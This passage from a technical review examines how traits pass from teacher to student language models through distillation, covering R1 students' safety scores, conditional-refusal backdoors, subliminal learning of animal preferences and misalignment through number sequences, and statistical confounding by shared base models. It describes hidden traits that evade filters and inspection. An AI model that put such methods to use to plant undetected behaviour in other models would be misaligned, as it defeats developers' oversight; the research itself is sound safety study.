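On risk identification, five of the six students again score closer to their undistilled counterparts than to the teacher. The exception is the Llama 8B student, which is 5.0 points from the teacher and 7.3 from its counterpart. Even this resemblance is doubtful, because the undistilled Llama 8B was only 2.2 points from the teacher, and the student ended up further away, on the other side of the teacher's score. Regressing the six students' scores on their counterparts' scores gives a slope of 0.69 and an R² of 0.88, so a student's score depends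 heavily on the kind of model it started as.

The responsibility rate follows a different pattern. It ranges from 45% to 64% among the undistilled models but only from 47% to 54% among the students, and the same regression has a slope of almost zero (0.03). Distillation evidently made the students' rates similar to each other without bringing them close to the teacher's 67%.

The students' scores on discrimination fell whether or not the teacher's was low, so distillation itself is a likelier cause than anything specific to this teacher. The teacher is weak at identifying discriminatory content, scoring 50.22%, and all six students did worse at it than their undistilled counterparts. That result alone could easily be mistaken for inheritance. But all six students also refused fewer risky questions about discrimination, even though the teacher refused these at least as often as five of the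 six undistilled models.

These comparisons may also use the wrong baseline models. Zhang and colleagues treated "Instruct" models, which have already been trained as assistants, as the starting points for all six students. According to Yamaguchi and colleagues, the Llama 8B and Qwen 7B students started from versions without that training, so for at least those two, the difference between the undistilled model and the student is not simply the effect of distillation.

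### Why six students give no slope

The slope of students' scores against teachers' scores cannot be estimated from one teacher, because the covariance of the two and the variance of the teachers' scores are both zero, and zero divided by zero is undefined. On refusal, the average student scores 59.4% and the teacher 67.6%. A line with a slope of 0 and an intercept of 59.4 passes through that point, and so does a line with a slope of 1 and an intercept of −8.2. The first line would mean that the choice of teacher makes no difference, and the second that students reproduce every difference between teachers but score 8.2 points lower. Testing more students of the same teacher would measure their average more precisely but would not help to choose between the lines.

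The mean shift in this family is −8.2 points for refusal, +2.6 for risk identification and +3.1 for the harm rate. With only one teacher, this shift is the whole transmission term.

Measuring how far each student moved from its starting point towards its teacher does not solve the problem. On risk identification, the Qwen 14B student covered 48% of the distance and the Qwen 1.5B student 15%, but the Llama 8B student covered 326% and the Qwen 7B student moved away by two and a half times the original distance. The last two figures are so large because both students started close to the teacher. Even the plausible figures include whatever change distillation from any other teacher would have caused. To remove that part, DeepSeek would have needed to train the same six students on a second version of R1 with a different refusal rate.

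Similarity between students of one teacher has the same limitation. Yamaguchi and colleagues took opening sentences from the Llama 8B student's reasoning about harmful requests, had both that student and the Qwen 7B student continue from them, and scored compliance from 0 to 1. For one request, which asked for help with identity theft, an opening that described it as something "someone is asking me" led to average compliance of 0.00 in the Llama student and 0.13 in the Qwen student. An opening that treated the crime as a puzzle to work out led to 0.98 and 1.00. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that both students may have learned this association from R1. But models with a different teacher might react the same way, and only comparing them with these students could show how much of the similarity comes from R1.

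### A teacher that changed after writing its lessons

R1's training may explain why its students did not acquire its rate of refusal. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes two stages of reinforcement learning, the second of which included a reward for safe answers. This reward came from a model trained on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled "safe" or "unsafe". Yamaguchi and colleagues point out that DeepSeek documented no such safety training for the students.

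The students' training text probably came from before that stage too. Guo and colleagues describe a set of about 800,000 training samples. A checkpoint from the end of the first stage generated about 600,000 of them, and most of the rest came from an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, and its training data. About three quarters of the samples are mathematics or programming, where there is little to refuse. If the students trained on this set, as its size suggests, the released R1 learned from the same text as they did and then had safety training that they never received. Testing the released model would then give the wrong teacher score for every distillation pair in the family.

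Teacher and students differ much more on political questions. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, collected 10,030 English prompts on topics sensitive in China that R1 would not properly answer, although three models from other developers did not flag them as harmful. R1 gave a stock reply favourable to China in 97.3% of cases and refused outright in the rest, skipping its usual reasoning in both. The six students deflected or refused only 0.15 to 0.30% of the same prompts, or 15 to 30 prompts each.

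Naseh and colleagues chose these prompts based on R1's behaviour, so R1 scores 100% on them by construction and might score lower on a fair retest. To compare topics evenly, they also made a second set of 30 questions on each of 96 topics, which they did not filter by R1's replies. R1 deflected or refused every question on 66 of the topics, and more than 90% of the questions on 86 of them. R1 therefore does have a strong tendency to deflect or refuse, and the students show almost none of it.

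DeepSeek's students could have learned R1's habit of deflecting political questions from text. Naseh and colleagues added a few of R1's stock replies to questions about Taiwan to 1,000 ordinary distillation samples, then trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the mixture. With ten such replies, the student deflected or refused 82% of 200 new questions about Taiwan, and with 30, 95.5%. The habit also spread to other political topics, while scores on three reasoning benchmarks changed little. Since 3% of the training text was enough, the most likely reason for the near-zero rates in DeepSeek's students is that their training text contained hardly any such replies.

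### Refusal that depends on a condition

The R1 students all learned from text, so we can't tell from them what another method would have passed on. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, compared methods directly. They trained teachers to refuse whenever a prompt met a certain condition and to behave normally otherwise, a hidden habit that security researchers call a backdoor. The teachers, Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-4B, each taught one student of their own size and one smaller student from the same family.

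Each student learned through one of four channels. The prompts asked for either number sequences or answers to ordinary questions, and the student learned from either the teacher's text (sequence distillation) or the teacher's probabilities (logit distillation). Each channel used 3,000 examples, and none was designed to demonstrate the conditional habit. A language model then judged whether each student refused test prompts that met the condition.

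Mansurov and colleagues tried four versions of the condition. The table covers the version that transferred best to the students. Under that version, the Qwen3 teacher refused 99% of the time and the Gemma teacher 100%.

| Student | Before distillation (%) | Text, numbers (%) | Text, ordinary questions (%) | Probabilities, numbers (%) | Probabilities, ordinary questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
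| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.0 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 9.0 | 69.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.5 | 19.0 |
| Gemma-4B | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 85.5 |
| Gemma-2B | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 2.5 | 56.5 |

Students trained on the teachers' text refused at most 3% of the time, while students trained on the teachers' probabilities over ordinary questions refused 19 to 85.5% of the time. The other three versions of the condition showed a similar but weaker contrast. Across all four versions, students trained on text refused at most 5.5% of the time, roughly the level of the undistilled models, while those trained on probabilities refused 6.5 to 85.5% of the time.

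These figures give a transmission ratio for the two students that match their teachers in size. The second teacher in the calculation is the unmodified model, whose student would start as an exact copy of it. Logit distillation would not change that student, because it already matches its teacher's probabilities, so its score before distillation can stand in for its score afterwards. The ratio is 69.0/99.0, or 0.70, for Qwen3-1.7B and 84.0/98.5, or 0.85, for Gemma-4B. When students train on the teachers' text instead of their probabilities, the same calculation gives 0.03 and 0.00. These students also share a base model with their teacher, which may have made the habit easier to pass on.

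Refusal rates depended on the prompts as well as the method. Under the condition in the table, Gemma-4B refused 85.5% of the time after learning from probabilities over ordinary questions, but only 2% after learning from probabilities over number prompts. Under another condition, the rates were 44% and 35%. Most of these results come from a single training run, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the contrast recurs in both families, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

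The teachers refused with one fixed sentence, which no student reproduced exactly. A test for that exact sentence would have scored every student at zero, including the one that refused 85.5% of the time in its own words.

### Knowledge that passed through every channel

Mansurov and colleagues gave other teachers a different hidden property by training them on two benchmarks of science questions, GPQA and ARC-Challenge. The training data included the test questions for GPQA but not for ARC-Challenge. Students then learned from these teachers through the same four channels, without seeing either benchmark. Their average accuracy rose in all four channels, including number sequences, by 1.9 to 4.8 points on GPQA and by 1.9 to 3.2 points on ARC-Challenge.

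The gains were uneven, and the Gemma students hardly improved on ARC-Challenge. Mansurov and colleagues suggest that Gemma-4B had little room to improve because it already scored 89.4%. A simpler explanation is that its teacher had no improvement to pass on, since training on the benchmark had left the teacher at 88.6%, slightly below the same model without that training.

They also trained Qwen3-0.6B students on a clean teacher, which had no benchmark training. On ARC-Challenge, the benchmark-trained teacher's students scored 3.5 to 8.9 points higher than the clean teacher's, depending on the channel. On GPQA, the difference was 4 to 5 points with ordinary questions but only 1 to 1.5 with number prompts. GPQA has 198 questions, so the smaller difference is only two or three answers and is weak evidence by itself.

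### What a sample leaves out

Mansurov and colleagues attribute the contrast to how often each property shows in the teacher's output. Benchmark training slightly shifts many of the teacher's probabilities, so even unrelated text carries some trace of it. A conditional habit mostly appears only when its condition is met, so a sample of ordinary answers contains almost no evidence of it.

A sample of the teacher's answers can miss a change in its behaviour. Suppose that training raises the teacher's probability of starting an answer to an ordinary question with a refusal from one in a million to one in 10,000. The expected number of refusals in 3,000 sampled answers is then 0.3, and there is about a 74% chance that the sample contains none. The teacher's probabilities, however, show the hundredfold increase at the start of all 3,000 answers. Each answer therefore gives the student a tiny signal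 in the same direction.

That explains how a student could become more likely to refuse, but not why it would refuse only under the condition. The students in the last column of the table refused only 4 to 6% of the time without the condition, so they had also learned the link between the condition and refusing. Perhaps the teacher's probability of refusing rises slightly on ordinary questions that partly resemble the condition. If so, students could also learn the link from the teacher's probabilities. Mansurov and colleagues did not test this.

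If this explanation is right, text will pass on refusal once it includes refusals, as Naseh and colleagues found when they added R1's stock replies.

### A habit of answering in Spanish

A habit that shows in every answer should pass to the student much more easily, but the training objective can still prevent it. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) instructed a teacher, Qwen2.5-3B, to reason only in Spanish, and trained a student, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on science questions without showing it that instruction. They varied whether the teacher or the student wrote the training text, and how the loss compared the two models' probabilities.

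The usual, forward Kullback–Leibler divergence weights each token by the teacher's probability p, while the reverse version, the sum of q·log(q/p), weights each token by the student's probability q. The two therefore differ in how strongly they correct disagreements between student and teacher.

Suppose that the next word could be English or Spanish. The teacher gives each language a probability of 0.5, and the student gives English 0.99 and Spanish 0.01. The raw score that sets the student's probability for Spanish gets a push proportional to

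forward: p − q = 0.5 − 0.01 = 0.49

reverse: q·[D − ln(q/p)] = 0.01 × (0.64 + 3.91) = 0.045

where D is the reverse divergence itself. The forward version pushes the student towards Spanish about eleven times as hard. Under the reverse version, a word that the student hardly ever considers has little effect on training, however much the teacher favours it.

Piskorz and colleagues collected 1,000 answers from each student, and GPT-5 judged whether each was mainly in Spanish. Three of the four combinations produced students that answered almost entirely in Spanish. The exception was the reverse divergence on text the student wrote itself, which produced a student that answered mostly in English. They suggest that when an answer has begun in English, English remains a plausible continuation under the teacher, so the student can keep the reverse divergence low by staying in English. When the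 teacher writes the text, the student has to continue passages that are already in Spanish, and it learns to answer in Spanish with either divergence.

Each combination had only one run at each of two learning rates, and the teacher was following an instruction rather than a trained habit, so the result may not extend to traits that come from training. Nor does it make this combination a reliable filter, because Tang and Yen's on-policy runs also used the reverse divergence on the student's own text and still passed on 24 to 29% of the difference in harm avoidance.

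The amount of skill a method passes on also does not indicate which habits will come with it. In Piskorz and colleagues' main experiments, which used other models and three reasoning tasks, the best average accuracy was 72% when the student wrote the text and 73% when the teacher did.

### One slope for each trait and channel

The table compares three traits in Qwen3-0.6B students. It gives rough transmission ratios for ordinary questions, with the unmodified Qwen3-1.7B as the second teacher. Mansurov and colleagues trained no student on a clean teacher for refusal, so that ratio uses the student's score before distillation instead.

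| Trait | Ratio, teacher's text | Ratio, teacher's probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge accuracy | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| GPQA accuracy | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Refusal under the condition | 0.00 | 0.19 |

Switching from text to probabilities barely changes the ratios for the two benchmarks, but students pick up some of the teacher's refusal habit only through probabilities. GPQA accuracy passes on better than refusal through text and slightly worse through probabilities, although a difference as small as 0.12 against 0.19 may not appear in a second training run.

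A transmission slope therefore depends on both the trait and the channel, which includes the prompts and the loss as well as the choice between text and probabilities. No single correction could convert slopes measured with text into slopes for probabilities, because the correction would differ from trait to trait. Saying that refusal has a slope of zero without specifying the channel is incomplete, like giving a heritability without specifying the population.

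## Preferences passed through number sequences: the effect of a shared base model

Two of the students that learned to refuse shared a base model with their teacher, but the refusal results can't show how much this helped. The effect of a shared base model is easier to see with a preference for one animal, which can pass from teacher to student through lists of numbers.

### A liking for owls

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told a model that it loved owls and then asked it to continue short lists of numbers. They threw away any reply that broke a strict number format and trained a fresh copy of the same model on the rest. The student came to prefer owls, although no animal appeared in its training text. Subliminal learning, as they called it, is sequence distillation with text that has no visible connection to the trait.

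Nature published the work in April 2026. Nature Asia's press release, *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), reports that a student trained on the numbers mentioned its teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for the student of a control teacher that had no favourite. The students therefore differ by more than 48 percentage points, and the teachers can differ by at most 100, so the transmission ratio is at least 0.48.

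The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote computer code or worked through mathematics problems. Students of a misaligned teacher, one that tends to give harmful answers, also became misaligned, even after Cloud and colleagues removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The researchers searched the training text for traces of the traits by reading it and by asking language models to classify it, but neither method reliably found any.

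### Why the base model might matter

The preference mostly did not pass to students whose base model differed from the teacher's. Numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano passed the preference to students based on GPT-4.1 nano but not to students based on Qwen2.5. Preferences did pass between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o in both directions, and Cloud and colleagues think this is because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint.

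They also proved a theorem that suggests why. Suppose that teacher and student start with the same parameters, and that training then changes the teacher's parameters by a small amount Δ. On any input, the outputs of the two models now differ by about JΔ, where J records how strongly each output responds to each parameter. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, then

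student's step = η·JᵀJΔ

overlap of that step with Δ = η·|JΔ|² ≥ 0

where η is the size of the step. The overlap is a sum of squares, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the input was. A list of numbers can therefore pull the student towards the teacher's parameters, and with them towards its taste in animals.

The argument doesn't hold when the base models differ. Most of the difference in outputs is then unrelated to Δ, and the same parameter may have a different function in each network, so the step could be in any direction. But the theorem covers only a small step from a common starting point. It doesn't give the size of the effect or rule out transfer between different models.

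Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that telling a model to love an animal shifts its internal activity in a fairly consistent direction, and that training a student on the resulting numbers shifts its activity in nearly the same direction. They extracted such directions from a Qwen model and an OLMo model for ten traits. Adding a model's own direction to its activity helped it predict numbers written by the same model under the same instruction. When OLMo had to predict Qwen's numbers, adding OLMo's direction made its predictions worse. A liking for cats evidently affects Qwen's numbers differently from OLMo's.

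Text with words in it can carry a trait to a wider range of models than number sequences can. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, review experiments on "phantom transfer", in which the teacher answers ordinary questions and filters remove every mention of its preference. These preferences cross between models, but human readers and language-model judges can often find subtle traces of them in the text, which any model that understands the text could also pick up. The harm-avoiding teachers' worked solutions, which influenced students from three other developers, may contain similar traces.

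However, ordinary answers don't always pass a teacher's abilities to a student with a different base model. *Beyond Owls* (2026) describes a Qwen teacher that had learned to count letters with 97.6% accuracy and then answered 11,000 unrelated instructions. A student based on the same model got better at counting letters after training on these answers, while the student of a control teacher stayed at 26.6%. A student based on a Nemotron model scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its own control and 9.8% before training.

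Null results need some caution, because the way the student is trained can matter as much as its base model. Feng and colleagues trained copies of one model on the same 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher. The student named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time when they updated all the parameters, and 87% of the time when they used the smallest possible low-rank adapter (LoRA, a small set of added parameters trained while the original ones stay fixed). They found that updating all the parameters can also pass on the preference, given far more data, whereas *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) had concluded that the phenomenon depends on such adapters.

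### Degrees of relatedness

The base models of a teacher and student can be partly alike. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) studied these intermediate cases in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, mostly with Pythia-160M, a small open model. Pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text, starts from random parameter values and goes through the text in a particular order. Variants of Pythia exist that share the starting values, the order, both or neither.

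"Initialization" has two meanings here. In the theorem, it means the parameters that teacher and student have just before the training under study, so a shared initialization is a shared base model. In the Pythia experiments, it means the random values before pretraining. The theorem does not cover two models that started from the same random values but saw the data in different orders, because their parameters diverged during pretraining.

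Tang and colleagues made each teacher by training a model to complete sentences such as "My favorite animal is the" with one particular animal. The trait score is the probability that a model gives to that animal on 50 other sentences of this kind. Each student learned from 10,000 of the teacher's number sequences, and a matching control student learned from numbers from the teacher's base model. They repeated this with many training settings and counted a run as successful if the student scored higher than every control student for the same pair of models and the same animal. The table gives the share of runs that succeeded and, for those runs only, the median gain over the matching control.

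| Relation between the two base models | Runs that beat every control (%) | Median gain in those runs (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: same model | 97 | 35.3 |
| Pythia: same initialization, different data order | 47 | 6.0 |
| Pythia: different initialization, same data order | 16 | 1.9 |
| Pythia: both different | 19 | 0.8 |
| OLMo: same model | 86 | 9.6 |
| OLMo: same initialization, different text | 37 | 2.1 |
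| OLMo: different initialization, same text | 48 | 3.4 |
| OLMo: both different | 37 | 2.5 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18 | 1.9 |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14 | 2.5 |

Even 19% is far more than chance would produce. It represents 5,010 runs, and when Tang and colleagues randomly shuffled the labels of treated and control runs, 95% of the shuffles gave fewer than about 590. A shared base is therefore not necessary for a preference to pass from teacher to student. But the other 81% of runs did not stand out from the controls, and the median of 0.8 points excludes them. The average over all runs is a fairer comparison, and for the dog preference it was about 45 points higher when teacher and student had the same base than when their bases shared neither initialization nor data order.

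Sharing an initialization also increased transfer in Pythia, by about 7 points for the dog preference, but sharing only the data order made no clear difference. In OLMo, sharing an initialization gave no detectable advantage. The only pattern common to both families is that transfer was weaker when the teacher and student had different base models than when they had the same one.

That drop is surprisingly sharp. Tang and colleagues pretrained Pythia-160M again on different hardware, using the original starting values, data order and settings. Preferences passed between the original and the copy only about as well as between models with different data orders. The large benefit comes from having the same parameters, which the same recipe doesn't guarantee. Published information about how models are related can also be wrong. Three released Pythia variants were supposed to have their own starting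 values but had the original's, so Tang and colleagues had to pretrain replacements.

They also tested which features of the number lists transmit the preference. They replaced every number in the base model's lists with one drawn at random, in proportion to how often the biased teacher began a list with it. These lists had none of the teacher's ordering, but training on them still produced 40 to 92% of the same-model effect in Pythia and 5 to 36% in OLMo. Part of the signal can therefore be simply how often each number appears, though whether those frequencies produce a preference for dogs still depends on the student.

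### Probabilities in place of numbers

With on-policy distillation, the advantage of a shared base disappeared. For these runs, Tang and colleagues trained the teachers on synthetic documents that mentioned in passing how popular an animal is, and the control teachers on similar documents without animals. The students wrote continuations of ordinary text, and continuations that mentioned an animal did not count towards the loss.

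Every student in the Pythia comparisons scored above its control, whatever the relation between the base models, and students that shared a base with the teacher did no better than the rest. The preference for bears also transferred between models of different sizes and families in 26 of 30 pairs. In 13 of the 30, the student gained more from the other model's teacher than from a teacher made from its own base. The four pairs in which the preference did not transfer all paired a large teacher with the smallest Pythia.

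Preferences pass more easily through a teacher's token probabilities than through the numbers it generates. A teacher with a preference for bears gives the word "bear" slightly more probability in many contexts, and the student is exposed to this even when the word never appears in the text. The two models don't need a shared base if their tokenizers divide text into tokens in the same way, because the same token then represents "bear" in both. In a related experiment, Tang and colleagues trained on only the teacher's ten most likely tokens at each point, then removed the names of ten animals from the comparison. This sharply reduced transfer between models with the same base and almost eliminated it from Pythia-160M to the larger Pythia-410M. The transfer that remained in the same-base pair may depend on the shared base, although some of the tokens left in the comparison could still have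 hinted at bears.

### Senders and receivers

Some models are good at passing on a preference and others at acquiring one. Tang and colleagues showed this by pairing a model with earlier versions of itself. They took 13 checkpoints from the second half of Pythia-160M's pretraining, made teachers from each and trained students from each on every teacher's numbers. They did the same for nine variants of the model and for three more animals, then fitted each 13-by-13 grid with

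transfer = (teacher factor) × (student factor) + (bonus for checkpoints close together)

Cross-validation, which fits the equation to part of a grid and uses it to predict the rest, gave an R² of 0.90 to 0.97. The product without the bonus reached 0.79 to 0.96, and adding the two factors instead of multiplying them did much worse. The full equation also predicted three of four OLMo grids well. These grids pair checkpoints from a single pretraining run, so the equation might not hold for unrelated models.

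If the teacher and student effects multiply, the difference between the same two teachers' effects can vary widely with the student. Suppose two teachers have factors of 0.2 and 0.8, and two students have factors of 10 and 50. The less receptive student gains 2 points from one teacher and 8 from the other, a difference of 6, while the more receptive student gains 10 and 40, a difference of 30. A transmission slope therefore depends on the kind of student as well as the set of teachers.

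The teacher factor differs from the teacher's trait score. Teachers made from early checkpoints completed nearly every test sentence with their animal but passed on very little of the preference. The ability to pass on a preference and the ability to acquire one also develop at different times. In the on-policy experiments, teachers made from a checkpoint only 2,000 steps into pretraining passed the bear preference to mature students, but mature teachers, whose own preference was stronger, passed almost none of it to students at 2,000 steps. If each student becomes the next teacher, every generation needs both abilities.

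How well the teacher's score predicts the student's also depends on the student's base model. Tang and colleagues used Pythia-160M to make 102 teachers that prefer dogs, then trained a student of each teacher on each of seven base models. When the student shared the teacher's base, the ranking of the teachers' scores explained 74% of the variation in the ranking of the students' gains. For the six other bases, all close relatives, it explained 12 to 44%. Even with a shared base, the students of the 60 teachers that scored above 99% had scores ranging from 4% to 97%.

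### The teacher and the author of the text

In sequence distillation, the teacher writes the training text, so experimenters can't vary the teacher and the text separately. They can in logit distillation, because a teacher can supply probabilities for text that another model wrote. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin and colleagues used this to study misalignment. They trained teachers to give harmful answers to one narrow kind of request, such as medical advice. Students with the same base model then learned from these teachers on harmless questions or mathematics problems. The trait score is the share of coherent answers that a language-model judge rated as clearly unsafe, false or unhelpful.

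For Llama-3.1-8B, the teachers averaged 83.3% and the unmodified model 6.7%. The ratios below use the unmodified model as the second teacher, as the refusal ratios did.

| Channel | After harmless questions (%) | Ratio | After mathematics (%) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence distillation | 57.6 | 0.66 | 25.6 | 0.25 |
| On-policy distillation | 67.2 | 0.79 | 24.5 | 0.23 |
| Logit distillation | 71.5 | 0.85 | 31.8 | 0.33 |

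Students trained on mathematics picked up much less of the teacher's preferences, although they trained on six times as many answers. With harmless questions, students picked up more through on-policy distillation than by training on the teacher's text. The reverse was true in the harm-avoidance experiments, where the students had different base models from their teachers. The shared base model may explain the difference, but the on-policy students also received less training in the harm-avoidance experiments.

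Askin and colleagues then kept the teacher the same and changed the model that wrote the text. Students of a misaligned Qwen3-14B averaged 62.4% when a Qwen model wrote the answers, 59.9% when an OLMo model did and 58.9% when a Llama model did. With a Llama teacher, changing the model that wrote the answers made a difference of at most 3 points. Changing the teacher had a much larger effect. One Qwen teacher had been trained to give bad medical tutoring and another to write bad summaries about sport, and each supplied probabilities for its own answers and for the other's. On four test sets, the tutoring teacher's students averaged 52.8% and 51.7%, and the summarizing teacher's students averaged 12.8% and 16.4%.

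So misalignment can pass through text written by a model from another family, but the teacher and student in these experiments always had the same base model. The experiments don't show what a student with a different base would have picked up.

### Two effects of a shared base

A shared base model can make a student resemble its teacher in two ways. It gives them shared habits before distillation, and it can increase how much distillation passes on. The number-sequence experiments measure the second effect, because every student has a control with the same base. A survey of existing models has no such controls, so it also counts habits that teacher and student already shared.

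A simple model shows how large the resulting error can be. Suppose that

student = a + β·teacher + γ·base

where "base" is the trait score of the student's base model before distillation. The coefficient β is what a researcher wants to know, the effect of the teacher's score on the student's. The coefficient γ is how much of its original behaviour the student keeps. If each teacher has the same base as its student, then teachers with high scores tend to have students whose base scores are high too, and a regression of students on teachers gives

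raw slope = β + γ·k, with k = Cov(base, teacher) / Var(teacher)

If the effects of teacher training are unrelated to the base models' scores, k is the share of the variance among teachers that comes from their bases. With β = 0.2, γ = 0.6 and k = 0.5, the raw slope is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5, which is 2.5 times the true effect.

A γ of 0.6 is not far-fetched. The corresponding slope for risk identification among DeepSeek's students was 0.69.

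It is tempting to subtract the base's score from the student's and ask whether the change depends on the teacher. This replaces γ with γ − 1:

slope of the change = β + (γ − 1)·k

With the same numbers, the result is 0.2 − 0.2 = 0, so the teacher's influence seems to have disappeared. Four invented pairs, with a = 5, show how this happens.

| Base | Teacher | Student | Student minus base |
|---|---|---|---|
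| 20 | 10 | 19 | −1 |
| 20 | 30 | 23 | +3 |
| 40 | 30 | 35 | −5 |
| 40 | 50 | 39 | −1 |

Among pairs with the same base, a 20-point difference between teachers corresponds to a 4-point difference between students, which gives the true value of 0.2. Across the whole table, student scores rise by 20 points as teacher scores rise by 40, a slope of 0.5. The changes in the last column show no overall trend, because students with a high-scoring base had further to fall and also tended to have high-scoring teachers. Subtracting the base score assumes that, apart from the teacher's influence, students would have kept all of the base's behaviour (γ = 1), but these students kept only 60% of it.

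*Analyses of 'change scores' do not estimate causal effects in observational data* shows with simulations that such change scores mislead whenever the starting value influences both the supposed cause and the outcome, as the base's score does here. The result can even have the wrong sign. If γ were 0.4, the slope of the change would be −0.1, and sycophantic teachers would seem to make their students less sycophantic. *Target parameters and bias in non-causal change-score analyses with measurement errors* notes that estimates with and without adjustment for the starting value can have opposite signs, which statisticians call Lord's paradox.

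Adding the base's score as a second predictor recovers both coefficients, 0.2 and 0.6, if the regression model is right, the scores have little noise, and the teachers have moved away from their bases by different amounts. Without that variation, the two predictors are nearly the same. Regressing the student's change on the teacher's change also gives 0.2 in the table, but only because the teachers' changes there are unrelated to their bases' scores. Noise in the base's score would also distort this estimate, because it enters both changes and would make them rise and fall together even if the teacher had no effect.

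### Adoption and cross-fostering

Biologists face the same difficulty when parents pass on both genes and an upbringing. Antisocial parents, for example, may pass on genes that predispose their children to antisocial behaviour and also raise them in a volatile home. *The estimation of environmental and genetic parental influences* explains that this correlation between genes and upbringing biases estimates of genetic effects upwards. *Heritability of telomere variation* advises against simple parent–offspring regression when relatives share an environment.

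More data from ordinary families may not separate genetic from cultural inheritance. In *Multifactorial Inheritance with Cultural Transmission and Assortative Mating*, Rice, Cloninger and Reich (1978) divided a trait into a genetic part, a culturally transmitted part and everything else. If a parent's culture influences a child exactly as strongly as a parent's genes do, almost every correlation between relatives depends only on the sum of the first two parts. A purely genetic account and a purely cultural one then fit equally well, and only data on relatives who grew up apart can distinguish them. Distillation pairs in which every student shares its teacher's base model resemble ordinary families, with the base model corresponding to the genes and the teacher to the upbringing.

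Adopted children get their genes from their birth parents but grow up with their adoptive parents, so researchers can separate the effects of genes and upbringing. This is harder if the agency placed children with people like their birth parents. Animal researchers can avoid such selective placement by choosing which family raises each animal. *The Double Pedigree* proposes exchanging half of each brood between families with different behavioural traditions, so that siblings grow up under different traditions and each bird has separate genetic and cultural pedigrees.

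The equivalent of cross-fostering for models is to make teachers from two base models, A and B, and train students from each base on both sets of teachers. If a student from base A resembles a teacher from base B, a shared base can't be the reason. Cross-fostering works better with models than with birds because an experimenter can train exact copies of one student on any number of teachers, and no copy has had any contact with a teacher beforehand.

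*Exploring the genetics of nestling personality traits in a wild passerine bird* explains that, in cross-fostering, doubling the share of variance associated with the nest of origin gives only an upper limit on heritability, because siblings can resemble each other for reasons other than additive genetic effects. An exchange of models would have a similar limit, because the "base effect" would combine the effects of size, architecture and all earlier training.

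Fostering also changes what the experiment measures. Tang and colleagues' number sequences passed on preferences much more effectively to students with the teacher's own base model, so a slope from fostered students would be far too low for a developer who distils a model into a copy of itself. Both slopes can be correct for their own kind of student, but a study that averages them would report a figure that applies to neither kind.

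### What control teachers and a fixed student base remove

A control teacher removes the resemblance that existed before distillation. If two students have the same base, and one learns from the trained teacher and the other from the control, then a and γ·base are the same for both and drop out of the difference:

difference between students = β·(difference between teachers)

This is why the transmission ratio doesn't need the base's score. A good control teacher also removes the side effects of training a teacher. In the number experiments, the control numbers came from a model without this training, so some of the side effects remained. For example, Pythia-160M normally continued a list with about 13 numbers, but the typical dog-loving teacher stopped after two. Tang and colleagues could still rule out a general disturbance as the cause, because in students with the teacher's own base,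 the probability of the teacher's animal rose by 29 to 47 points while the combined probability of nine other animals fell slightly. For their on-policy experiments, they used a stricter control, a teacher given the same training on documents about other things.

If all students have the same base, γ·base is a constant, so it becomes part of the intercept and doesn't affect the slope. The students are also equally receptive. The students in the sycophancy regression did share a base. But a fixed student base doesn't control for differences between teachers. If only some of the teachers share the student's base, β varies among them, and the slope depends on how many teachers in the sample share it.

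Neither precaution shows how much a shared base increases transmission. Measuring that requires training the same student on teachers made from its own base and on teachers made from another, each with a matching control. A fully crossed design includes this comparison. In the refusal experiments, students with a different base from the teacher's acquired less of the habit than students with the same base, but they were also smaller, so either difference could explain the weaker transmission.

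## One preference followed over ten generations

The slopes and ratios so far all describe a single round of distillation, but a student can then teach another student. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) followed a preference for owls through ten rounds. Its results show that the long-run effect can be very different from what we would get by multiplying the single-round effect, for example by assuming that if half of a trait survives one round, a quarter will survive two.

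### Three lines of descent and a control

Vo and colleagues began each line by training a copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 90 short exchanges in which every answer named the owl, even when the question was only a request for something interesting. This copy was the first teacher, and the only model in its line trained on text about owls. The first round followed the number-sequence method of Cloud and colleagues. The teacher continued 30,000 lists of numbers, and the student was a fresh copy of the original model. That student wrote the numbers for the next fresh copy, and so on to the tenth generation.

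Vo and colleagues tested every generation in two ways, using the same 20 questions. Each question asks the model to choose an animal, such as one to follow on a live nature camera. One, the keyword test, measures the share of each model's 60 answers that contain "owl", "owls" or "owlet". An answer can mention an owl without preferring it, but a human annotator who checked 340 answers without seeing the test's results agreed with all of them.

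The activation probe measures what happens inside the model before it writes anything. At each layer, the model's internal activity at the last token of the prompt is a long list of numbers, h. The probe compares it with the base model's:

probe score = v · [h(model) − h(base)]

Here v is the average shift that owl training caused in the teachers of the other two lines, scaled to length 1, so a line's own teacher does not affect the direction used to score it. The base model scores zero by definition, and a student scores high if its activity has shifted in the same direction as that of the owl teachers.

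In a control line, an untrained copy of the base model wrote the numbers for the first of two generations of students. The students' probe scores stayed within one unit of zero, whereas the owl teachers scored 158 to 170. Learning number lists therefore does not by itself move a model towards the owl teachers.

The table gives the results for the three main lines. Probe scores come from layer 24 of 28 and are percentages of the score of each line's teacher.

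| Line | Teacher's replies that passed the filter (%) | Owl mentions, teacher (%) | After one round (%) | After ten rounds (%) | Probe, after one round (%) | Probe, after ten rounds (%) |
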